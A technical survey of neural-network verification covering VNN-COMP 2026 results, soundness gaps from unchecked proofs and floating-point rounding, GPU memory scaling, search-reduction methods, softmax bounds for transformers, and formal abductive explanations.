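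A competitive verifier can now be built quickly. Doug Wehbe and Bak had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write Vibecheck over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers and came second with 3,108 problems solved, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018.

α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. Some of that lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, since its team proposed seven of them. The rules also let developers tune their tools for each benchmark, but NeuralSAT's developers ran theirs without tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future rounds.

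Tests outside the competition were less one-sided. They covered 38 classifiers for CIFAR images and 41 for handwritten digits, and used about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years of computation. The best verifiers strongly complemented one another, and none was consistently ahead. The 2022 competition results showed the same pattern.

In 2026, tools still settled a few properties that others missed. Among the attack-resistant classifiers, Vibecheck found a counterexample in four seconds for a property that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle. NeuralSAT proved two properties there that Vibecheck missed, although Vibecheck solved more overall. On another benchmark, n2v, a new Python tool that finished eighth, took 11 seconds to find a counterexample that took α,β-CROWN 76 seconds and that Vibecheck missed. Running several tools still makes sense for a user with one important property to check, though the gain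 over running α,β-CROWN alone now looks small.

### Proofs that nobody checks

The competition checks counterexamples directly, but not proofs. When a tool reports a violation, it must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that claims a proof outputs only "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists, and the organisers accept this unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

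Under this rule, SobolBox received credit in 2026 for 204 "property holds" verdicts, all based on sampling. On the image-generator benchmark, it gave wrong answers on two properties for which other tools had counterexamples, and the penalties wiped out its score there. The other verdicts may all be true, but sampling can't have proved them.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's other results give reason to doubt the 200 proofs. It proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, other tools found counterexamples to eight properties, and ACT got seven of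 them wrong. The 200 proofs could still be real, but there is no independent evidence for them.

Two benchmarks address this problem by using problems whose answers their designers know in advance. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using a construction much like the one in the NP-completeness proof. Half of the formulas have a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright each answered all 100 correctly, and α,β-CROWN took about a second or less per formula. This speed is compatible with NP-completeness, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and random formulas needn't be the hardest.

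SoundnessBench tests verifiers more strictly, using networks with hidden counterexamples that standard gradient attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that treats a failed attack as a sign of safety will therefore give detectably wrong answers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples among the 60 problems and SuperSimple's attack found none, so the design works at least against simple attacks. Vibecheck found 39, n2v 14 and PyRAT 7, all without a wrong answer. NeuralSAT found 13 but gave eight wrong answers.

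α,β-CROWN also made one error here, even though its own team designed the benchmark. It cost the tool first place, because 59 right answers and one wrong one are worth less than Vibecheck's 53 right answers. No tool established the true answer to that problem, so the error was most likely an invalid counterexample. A false proof would have gone unnoticed.

The counts of wrong answers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples waste a user's time, but false proofs are more serious because they can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. In the main track, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, nnenum had 58 and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor showing partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it had found.

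### Proofs about formulas and proofs about programs

A bug-free verifier can still be wrong about how a network behaves when it runs on a computer. Most verification methods treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again.

A property proved for exact arithmetic can fail in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, even for a network with one hidden neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(x + 100,000,000), and the output subtracts 100,000,000 from its value. In exact arithmetic, the output equals x for every positive x. Suppose also that the specification requires the output to stay above 0.4 when x is between 0.5 and 1. Linear bound propagation proves this, because the two large numbers cancel when the backward pass substitutes the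 neuron's formula into the output's. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the neuron's value rounds to 100,000,000, so the network outputs 0 for every permitted input and violates the specification.

The verifier and the running network disagree here because they do the same sum in a different order. More careful rounding inside the verifier wouldn't help. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but in this example its calculation involves no rounding, since 100,000,000 minus 100,000,000 is exactly 0.

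A graphics card splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine the parts in a different order than an ordinary processor would. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines, and a proof about the formula does not exactly cover what either machine computes.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so rounding usually affects only the last few digits of an output. A robustness proof still holds on real hardware if its margin is larger than the rounding error. For example, the verdict holds if a verifier proves that the correct class leads by at least 0.01 and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.0001. But a verifier normally stops as soon as its lower limit on the lead reaches zero, which may leave no margin, and the limit on the rounding error also needs a proof. A dishonest developer could also plant large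 cancelling numbers in a network so that it passes verification but behaves differently in use.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The competition ran into this problem in 2025. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance for such differences and once with a small tolerance. The only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. This suggests that there were too few borderline cases to affect the leading tools' ranks, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right.

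Allowing a numerical tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below zero, and the output's true maximum is −0.00005. A sound verifier can prove the property, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an attack that reaches −0.00005 also counts as a success.

The organisers tightened the check in 2026. They run each proposed counterexample with a fixed version of the software, on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalised.

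Contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and this happened at least once in 2026. One benchmark has 50 properties of a cruise-control network. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, all without penalties. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the scoring must have counted at least one property as both proved and violated. The tolerance rule is the most likely explanation.

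Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a compromise. Fixing the software version makes the check repeatable, but the check still rounds its calculations, so its result can differ from the one given by the exact arithmetic many verifiers assume. For an input very close to the boundary, no check of this kind can give an answer that holds on every machine.

### What tool builders offer

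PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the only 2026 entrant whose developers claim floating-point soundness in their description of the tool, and they limit the claim to runs on CPUs. Their 2025 description had no such limit, and the tool competed that year on a machine without a graphics card. In 2026 it competed on a machine with one, so the claim may not cover all of its results from that year. The description also doesn't specify whether the claim holds when the network runs on different hardware from the verifier.

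The ACT team compares the limits that its tool computes with values from sampled runs of the network. A value outside the limits exposes a bug. This test is sensible and takes little compute, but like any sampling it can miss errors, and ACT's wrong answers on the distorted digits show that it isn't enough to make the tool reliable.

The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to write out their proofs, so that a separate and much simpler program can check every step. This would rule out sampling tools such as SobolBox, which would have no proof to submit. It would also catch most bugs in verifiers, including bugs in AI-written code. It wouldn't by itself deal with rounding in the network, because a proof can be correct for the network's formula and still not hold for the program that computes it.

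The most direct remedy is to verify the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, ranging from single activation functions and layers to complete networks. Each file follows the format of the software verification competition SV-COMP and contains the code, the property to prove and everything else a general software verifier needs. A verifier that works on such a file has to reason about the rounded operations in the order the program performs them.

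The designers established every correct answer beforehand, partly by building examples with a known answer and partly by trying every possible input. A computer can try every input for small components, such as a function with one 32-bit input, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A network with five such inputs, as many as ACAS Xu has, allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations, which is too many to test. A proof at this level covers only the order of operations in that C program. A version of the same network for a graphics card may add its numbers in a different order, and would need its own proof.

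## Controlled experiments on what limits verifiers

Competition scores show which problems a verifier fails to solve, but not why. A verifier may time out because each bound takes too long to compute, because it can fit only a few cases in memory at once, or because its bounds are so loose that it has too many cases to check. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of a verifier and rerunning it on the same networks and properties.

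### Speed on graphics cards

Verifiers became much faster when they moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards. DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds much as CROWN does, originally ran on ordinary processors. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took around 41 hours to check a single image on an 18-layer residual network (one with shortcuts that skip layers). Müller, Serre and colleagues rewrote the method for graphics cards as GPUPoly in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020). GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds.

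That is about four million times faster, on a deeper network, but hardware accounts for only part of the speed-up. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on a small window of the previous layer, so most coefficients in the backward pass are zero. GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients that can be nonzero, and skips steps that can't improve a bound. Programs built on standard libraries stored the zeros and ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. The networks were also easier to verify than most, because their developers had trained them with DiffAI, a method that keeps a network's bounds tight.

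GPUPoly is rigorous despite this speed. It uses interval arithmetic, so its bounds hold for every order in which a graphics card might add the numbers, which few later tools guarantee.

Müller and colleagues report that the method takes n² × N³ operations for a network of n layers with at most N neurons each. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the number of operations, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. This growth is steep but polynomial, so faster machines can compensate for moderate increases in network size.

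### Splitting the memory across two cards

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether a second graphics card relieves the memory shortage. They adapted two techniques for training large models and ran them on two 48-gigabyte cards.

Tensor parallelism gives each card half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficient tables from the backward pass. On the network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

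The saving comes with looser bounds in deeper networks. CROWN needs bounds on the hidden neurons, and computing them properly would require the cards to exchange data at every step, so the program uses interval propagation for hidden neurons inside the split layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the two-layer networks, the bounds matched the one-card results to within a ten-millionth. For the four-layer networks they were off by 2.5 to 5.6, and for the six-layer network by 750 to 792. All of these bounds were still correct, but one that is too loose by 750 can't prove that the right class leads by ten.

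Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights. Each card keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs that layer, and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one card, so the bounds agreed to the last bit in all eight tests. The savings were smaller:

| Width and number of layers | Parameters (estimated from the layer sizes) | Peak memory on one card | Peak memory per card with two |
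|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4 | 50–70 million | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4,096 × 8 | 120–135 million | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| 8,192 × 4 | 200–270 million | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |

Splitting the weights across two cards explains little of this saving. The weights of the widest four-layer network take up at most about 1.1 gigabytes, so moving half of them to the second card frees about half a gigabyte, yet peak memory fell by five gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to working buffers that the one-card program sets up and the two-card program avoids. A one-card program that avoided those buffers could probably save much of the same memory.

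None of these wide networks performs a useful task. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe no training for them and report memory use but no verdict on any property. Random weights would give much the same memory figures. The experiments show that bound propagation can run on networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, or a billion in a single layer, but not that the resulting bounds are tight enough to prove anything.

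### Why the slopes fill the memory

Splitting the weights between GPUs stops saving memory once the verifier tunes its slopes. The number of slopes grows with the number of bounds the verifier computes and, in branch and bound, with the number of cases in memory. For a digit classifier with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory in this case and added four megabytes of overhead.

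The same thing happened on a trained image classifier from the competition, a residual network that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. Its roughly 24 million parameters take up about 95 megabytes, but its slopes took up more than four gigabytes. The verifier proved a property of this network without branching, but it needed 4.6 gigabytes per card whether it used one card or two.

Memory is still a fairly flexible limit in branch and bound, because the user can choose how many cases to process at once. On the digit classifier, a batch of 4,096 cases used 1,537 megabytes and a batch of 512 used 212, so a card with less memory can do the same work in more rounds. Different cases also have different slopes, which a verifier could split across cards. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this as the next step, but they haven't built it, and they tested no more than two cards.

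Such measurements easily go wrong. The first comparison showed a 27-fold advantage for two cards over one, but only because the one-card program was automatically enlarging its batches, so the two programs were doing different amounts of work. The advantage disappeared when the workloads were equal.

### Cutting down the search

More memory lets a verifier process more cases at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases. Two additions to α,β-CROWN, both from a group at the University of Illinois, are designed to reduce it.

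BICCOS is Zhou and colleagues' cutting-plane method. A cutting plane turns a proof for one case into a constraint on the others, but on its own it rarely helps the search that produced it. Suppose the verifier has split on neurons 1 and 3 and has proved the case where both are off. Every remaining case already has at least one of them on, so a constraint requiring this adds nothing. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each constraint by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and checking that the proof still works. It also starts several small searches with different first splits, because a constraint from one search can be useful in another.

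Earlier methods took their cutting planes from a general-purpose optimisation solver. On networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, that solver couldn't finish its first calculation within 200 seconds. BICCOS doesn't need this solver. It raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 125 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet, a similar benchmark with 200 classes. No verifier could prove more than 168 properties on CIFAR-100 or 157 on Tiny ImageNet.

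Zhou and colleagues report that these networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, several times the 2.5 to 3.8 million that the competition report lists for CIFAR-100. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's residual network has 95 megabytes of weights, which fits the higher range better.

On a smaller CIFAR network, BICCOS cut the average number of cases from 63,810 to 9,903. The share of images with a proof rose from 45.5% to 49%, close to the upper bound of 50%. The gain was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where the average fell from 907 to 874. On hard problems, finding and strengthening the constraints adds roughly 5 to 30 seconds.

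*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Verifiers usually compute the hidden neurons' limits only once, at the start, because hidden neurons vastly outnumber outputs. Each split rules out some inputs, which could tighten those limits, but recomputing them for every case takes too long. In one network with up to 1,600 undecided neurons, a full recomputation took ten seconds per case.

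Clip-and-Verify reuses formulas that the verifier already has. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a split might imply that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Neither input can then be below 0, because the other is at most 1. A hidden neuron that computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −3.5 to 2.5 over the original inputs. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks both input ranges to [0, 1], which raises the neuron's lower limit to −0.5. "Complete clipping" also uses the constraint itself, which raises the lower limit to 0.5, reached at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The neuron is therefore always on, and the verifier never has to split on it.

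The relaxed version takes 0.3 seconds per case where the full recomputation took ten. The complete version reduces the number of cases more, but it doesn't always save time:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Total time without | Total time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with stability checks | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
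| Database and video-streaming networks | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On the stability checks, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each case took longer. On the database and video-streaming networks, the extra work per case took more time than having fewer cases saved. Across all three benchmarks, the verifier proved just one more property with complete clipping than without it.

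Clipping matters more on problems that were just out of reach without it. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tried to prove that controllers for a simulated drone are stable over large regions of flight states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days. With complete clipping, it completed the proof for one task in 22 hours, after checking 1.1 billion cases, and for a larger one in 29 hours, after checking 1.5 billion.

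On the image classifiers, clipping and cutting planes together raised the totals to 131 on CIFAR-100 and 144 on Tiny ImageNet. This settled 12 of the 49 CIFAR-100 properties that were still open and 9 of the 22 on Tiny ImageNet. In these runs BICCOS alone reached 121 and 138, slightly below its results from the year before, so some of the differences between methods probably come from settings or hardware.

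Even the largest of these reductions is small compared with exponential growth. It cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, a factor of 27. If every split doubles the number of cases, five extra splits would more than cancel that reduction.

### Tighter bounds compared with more search

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that compares extra search with better bounds on the same networks. The experiment limits the Euclidean size of the perturbations, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so the permitted images form a ball around the original rather than a box.

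Most verifiers enclose that ball in a box, because they track a separate interval for each value. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for a colour image with 3,072 values. The verifier's bounds must then hold for many images that the specification excludes. Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which arises when the linear bounds on the ReLUs are looser than they need to be over the chosen set.

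Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix produces a stretched and tilted ellipsoid. The group's earlier method, SDP-CROWN, enclosed it in another ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far too wide in the directions where the true shape is thin. The new method keeps the tilt and adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to fit. Doing this exactly would require semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues replace the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that a graphics card can check quickly, so the bounds remain correct but are somewhat looser than the exact ones.

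These are the results for one CIFAR-10 classifier with about 215,000 parameters and a permitted perturbation of size 32/255:

| Method | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, no branching | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN, with branching | 12.5% | 122 s |
| BICCOS, with branching and cutting planes | 13.5% | 123 s |
| SDP-CROWN, no branching | 9% | 8 s |
| Affine-image method, no branching | 39.5% | 25 s |
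| Affine-image method, with branching | 49% | 49 s |

Attacks fooled the classifier on so many images that no method could reach a verified accuracy above 63.5%. Adding branching to α-CROWN raised verified accuracy by 12 percentage points but took about fifty times as much computation, and cutting planes added one more point. Better bounds added 39 points without any branching. Chiu and colleagues explain that branching, cutting planes and clipping all lose their effect as the perturbation grows, because the number of undecided neurons rises quickly.

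The pattern held on all five networks with ordinary or attack-resistant training. The new bounds alone beat the best earlier method by 17 to 57.5 points, and by 27 to 63.5 points with branching. But these networks are small, with about 166,000 to 215,000 parameters. The largest network in the study has about 2.5 million, less than a fiftieth of VGG16's count, and its training limited how much its output can change with its input. Earlier bounds were already fairly tight for this network, so the new method without branching gained only three points, from 63.5% to 66.5%. The new method also works only for ReLU networks, which excludes transformers.

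### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers process an input as a list of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and their attention layers let each token draw on the others. For each token, the network computes a score for every token in the list, s₁ to s_K. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The layer then uses these weights to average values it computed from the tokens. A ReLU has one input, so a verifier can bound its output between two lines. A softmax weight depends on all K scores, and because the weights add up to 1, raising one must lower others. A verifier that bounds each weight separately does not account for this dependence.

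Bounding the weights separately gives a looser limit on the average, as an example with three tokens shows. The tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and exp(s) can be anywhere from 1 to 3 for each. The smallest possible weight for any one token is 1/(1 + 3 + 3), or 1/7, so separate bounds give a lower limit of 1 × 1/7 + 2 × 1/7, about 0.43, for the average. The true minimum is higher, at 0.6, because the second and third tokens can't both have a weight of 1/7. Each can have that weight only when the other's score is at its maximum.

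Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to compute this minimum exactly. They proved that the minimum always occurs when some number of the lowest-valued tokens have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. In the example, this leaves four candidates, with averages of 1, 0.6, 0.71 and 1. An image with 49 tokens has 50 candidates, compared with about 560 trillion combinations of highest and lowest scores.

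They tested the method on networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 3% of the full range. The share of correctly classified images that were proved robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for networks that divide each image into 16 tokens, and from 46.5% to 92.5% for those that use 49. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On a fuller transformer block that classifies pictures of clothing, with changes of up to 2%, the share of all test images that were both correctly classified and proved robust rose from 5.6% to 14%. That network classifies about 71% of the unaltered images correctly.

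On selected small attention layers, the method also took only 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, while branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds and proved fewer properties in two settings. In a complete block, though, the verifier still has to compute the limits on scores and values and bound the layers that follow. On digits, the whole procedure took 1.1 seconds per image, about ten times as long as CROWN alone, and the new softmax step took only 0.0002 seconds of that.

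These networks are tiny, with a single block and internal widths of 16 or 32. The clothing classifier with width 32 has roughly 10,000 to 16,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. The experiments don't test deep transformers, which would pass the looseness from one block into the next. Clip-and-Verify offers some evidence on slightly larger models, the competition's small vision transformers with about 76,000 parameters. It halved the average time on them but raised the share of proved properties only from 59% to 61%.

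### Which limits yield to more hardware

Memory is the easiest limit to relax. A verifier can process fewer cases at a time, split its data across several GPUs, or stop storing zeros, as GPUPoly did. Faster hardware also shortens each bound computation, but making every layer ten times wider multiplies the work by about a thousand. With a large enough budget, bound propagation could therefore run on networks well beyond VGG16, at least for a single pass.

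The number of cases is much harder to deal with. Cases are easy to spread over many machines, but if every split doubles their number, a thousand times as much hardware allows only about ten more splits. A network with more than a thousand undecided neurons may need far more than ten. Cutting planes and clipping have the same limitation, although they can let a verifier solve problems that were slightly out of its reach.

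Loose bounds are the hardest limit, because a faster machine only produces the same loose bound sooner. Vertex-Softmax, for example, already gives the best bound that any method can derive from separate limits on the scores, so further progress has to come from information that those limits discard, such as how the scores vary together. In Chiu and colleagues' comparison, better mathematics helped far more than additional search. DiffAI and training that limits a network's sensitivity suggest that researchers can also avoid the problem by building networks whose bounds are tight from the start.

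## Experiments with formal explanations

Checking a proposed abductive explanation takes one verifier query, but finding one takes many, because the explainer has to determine which features it can leave out. The compute needed for a formal explanation is therefore the compute for one verification multiplied by the number of queries.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which trivially guarantees the answer. It then goes through the features once, freeing each in turn and using the verifier to check whether the answer could now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free for the rest of the run. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation.

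The earlier four-feature example, a decision tree from Marques-Silva's slides, shows the steps. If x₁ is 1, the predicted class is the value of x₃. If x₁ is 0, the class is 1 whenever x₂ or x₄ is 1. The input to explain is (0, 0, 1, 1), with class 1.

1. Free x₁. With x₃ and x₄ both at 1, the class is 1 on either side of the tree, so x₁ stays free.
2. Free x₂ as well. The class is still always 1, so x₂ stays free.
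3. Free x₃ as well. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) now gets class 0, so the algorithm fixes x₃ again.
4. Free x₄. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) gets class 0, so the algorithm fixes x₄ again.

The explanation consists of features 3 and 4 and takes four calls to find. Going through the features in reverse order gives features 1 and 4 instead. On larger inputs, the order can also change the size of the explanation, so most explainers first try to free the features that seem to matter least.

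One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make the answer easier to change. If the algorithm had to keep a feature early on, it would have to keep it later too.

But the calls can't simply run in parallel. In the tree, freeing either x₁ or x₃ alone is safe, but freeing both allows the counterexample from step 3. Features 1 and 3 form a contrastive explanation, which is a set of features whose values can change the class while the rest stay fixed, and no smaller subset of them can do so. The only other one is feature 4 alone. Every abductive explanation must contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and some explainers use this rule to build one kind from the other.

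### What the number of calls costs

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so it needs 784 calls. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size VGG16 takes, has 150,528 values. Many explainers treat a pixel's three colour values as one feature, which reduces the number of calls to 50,176. If every call took the same time, one explanation would take:

| Time per call | 784 calls | 50,176 calls | 150,528 calls |
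|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13 minutes | 14 hours | 42 hours |
| 1 minute | 13 hours | 35 days | 105 days |
| 20 minutes | 11 days | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |

The verification competition sets an average time limit of twenty minutes for a VGG16 property. Many calls to the verifier would finish sooner, especially the early ones, when few pixels can change. But Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that the calls get harder as the run goes on, because every freed pixel enlarges the set of inputs that the verifier has to cover.

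### Unrestricted explanations since 2019

In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva published the first experiments with plain abductive explanations of neural networks, in which free features can take any value. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes their method, which turns the network into linear constraints over continuous and on-off variables and removes features one by one.

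In July 2026, Marques-Silva wrote that there had been "no observable improvements since then" for neural networks. He helped found this line of research, so he has no obvious reason to play down its progress. His slides show that only some kinds of model have this problem. Explainers can handle decision trees in polynomial time, and random forests are hard in theory but manageable in practice. Neural networks were hard in both theory and practice until 2022.

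Researchers still work on plain explanations. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* tries to make the constraints easier to solve, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) divides the input domain into slices. Both methods still remove features one at a time, so they don't reduce the number of queries, even if each query is faster.

Two months later, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) challenged Marques-Silva's statement more directly. It reports explanations for deep networks that earlier logic-based techniques couldn't handle. However, these explanations are of a different kind. They are formulas that can relate features to one another, such as 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7, which comes from an example in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025). The 2026 paper also describes its explanations as "large and complex", so more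 networks can be explained, but the explanations are still hard to read.

Another way around the difficulty is to ignore the network's weights and explain a sample of its behaviour. Marques-Silva's slides give a table of seven inputs with four features each. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has class 1. The four inputs of class 0 are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). All four have x₁ = 0, so x₁ = 1 is enough to explain the class within this table. An explainer can find such an explanation in polynomial time, however large the network is. But the guarantee covers only the inputs in the table, and the network could assign class 0 to another input with x₁ = 1.

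### Explanations within a distance

In a distance-restricted explanation, each free feature can move by at most ε from its actual value. Each query then becomes a local robustness question in which some features stay fixed, so explainers can use the fast verifiers built for robustness. According to Marques-Silva's slides, this approach had given neural networks "some practical scalability" by 2024.

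However, the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. An explanation might show that if a stop sign's red border is unchanged, the network's answer stays the same when every other pixel changes slightly in value. It doesn't show that the answer would stay the same if the lettering disappeared.

A more basic problem is that when the network is robust at the chosen ε, the verifier can free every pixel at once, which leaves an empty explanation. This result is correct, but it doesn't explain why the network recognised, say, a stop sign. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages its main results only over images for which the network isn't robust. A distance-restricted explanation describes robustness by identifying pixels that, if they stay fixed, keep small changes to the others from altering the answer. Its size depends on ε as well as on the network, so sizes from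 experiments with different ε aren't comparable.

### VeriX and VeriX+

Min Wu and colleagues introduced VeriX in 2023 and its successor VeriX+ in 2024. VeriX frees one pixel at a time, in an order based on how sensitive the network is to each pixel. VeriX+ uses binary search. It tries to free a batch of pixels with one verifier call, and if the verifier can't prove this is safe, it splits the batch in half and tries again.

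De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared the two searches using the same verifier. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten neurons each (about 8,000 parameters), the one-by-one search took 183 seconds per image and the binary search took 65 seconds. Both gave explanations of 71 pixels on average.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested the original VeriX+ against their own explainer, FAME, on a laptop-class processor. The parameter counts here come from adding up the published layer sizes:

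| Network | Parameters | VeriX+ explanation | VeriX+ time | FAME explanation | FAME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 8,100 | 280 features | 14 s | 225 features | 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 3,300 | 160 features | 57 s | 122 features | 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 31,000 | 313 features | 56 s | 333 features | 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 4,400 | 338 features | 185 s | 322 features | 7 s |

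These networks are even smaller than their parameter counts suggest. Each has only 20 ReLUs, so a verifier could try every on-off pattern, about a million in all. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for explanations that provably contain no superfluous features at 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, explainers could still find a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, but they couldn't prove that every pixel in the set was necessary.

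### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each call by verifying a smaller network. Many neurons behave almost identically over the permitted inputs. For example, a group of sigmoid neurons may all output values close to 1. The explainer removes such neurons and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with a guaranteed range. The reduced network then outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's output. A set of features that guarantees the answer in the reduced network therefore also guarantees it in the original.

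The reverse doesn't hold, because the ranges may be too wide to prove a guarantee that exists. When a query fails, the explainer looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the answer changes, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the explainer restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time until it reaches the full network.

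Using reduced networks cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds on a digit classifier with about 400,000 parameters. When both methods had to stop after 100 seconds, the explanation had 204 of 784 pixels with the reduced networks and 409 without them. The average time fell from 31 to 20 minutes on a CIFAR-10 photo classifier, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on a traffic sign classifier.

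The sizes of the last two networks are unclear. Their published layer tables list 32,768 and 4,608 inputs to the first fully connected layer, the same as the number of weights in the preceding convolutional layer. This looks like a mistake, and it matters because the first fully connected layer would hold nearly all of each network's parameters. If the tables are correct, the networks have about 4.2 million and 600,000 parameters.

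Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular explainers that rely on sampling. Anchors took only about half a second per digit, but just 25% of its explanations guaranteed the answer within the permitted distance, and on the photographs just 3% did. For SIS, the figures were 22% and 0%. Formal explainers are much slower, but the alternatives' explanations usually lack the guarantee they appear to have.

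### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

FAME avoids most of the separate calls. It uses a backward pass of linear bounds, like CROWN's, to get a formula in the original inputs. The formula shows how much each pixel could reduce the correct class's lead over each rival class. FAME can then free any group of pixels whose combined effect is too small to overturn the lead.

An example in the appendix of *FAME* has two rival classes and three pixels. The correct class leads the first rival by 10 and the second by 20. Freeing pixel A could reduce these leads by 2 and 8, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. The method frees C first because it uses at most 30% of either lead, compared with 40% for A and 70% for B. Also freeing A brings the total reductions to 5 and 11, which are still smaller than the leads. Freeing B as well would bring the first total to 12, more than the lead of 10,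 so B stays fixed. By adding up the effects, the method avoids freeing pixels that are safe to free individually but not together.

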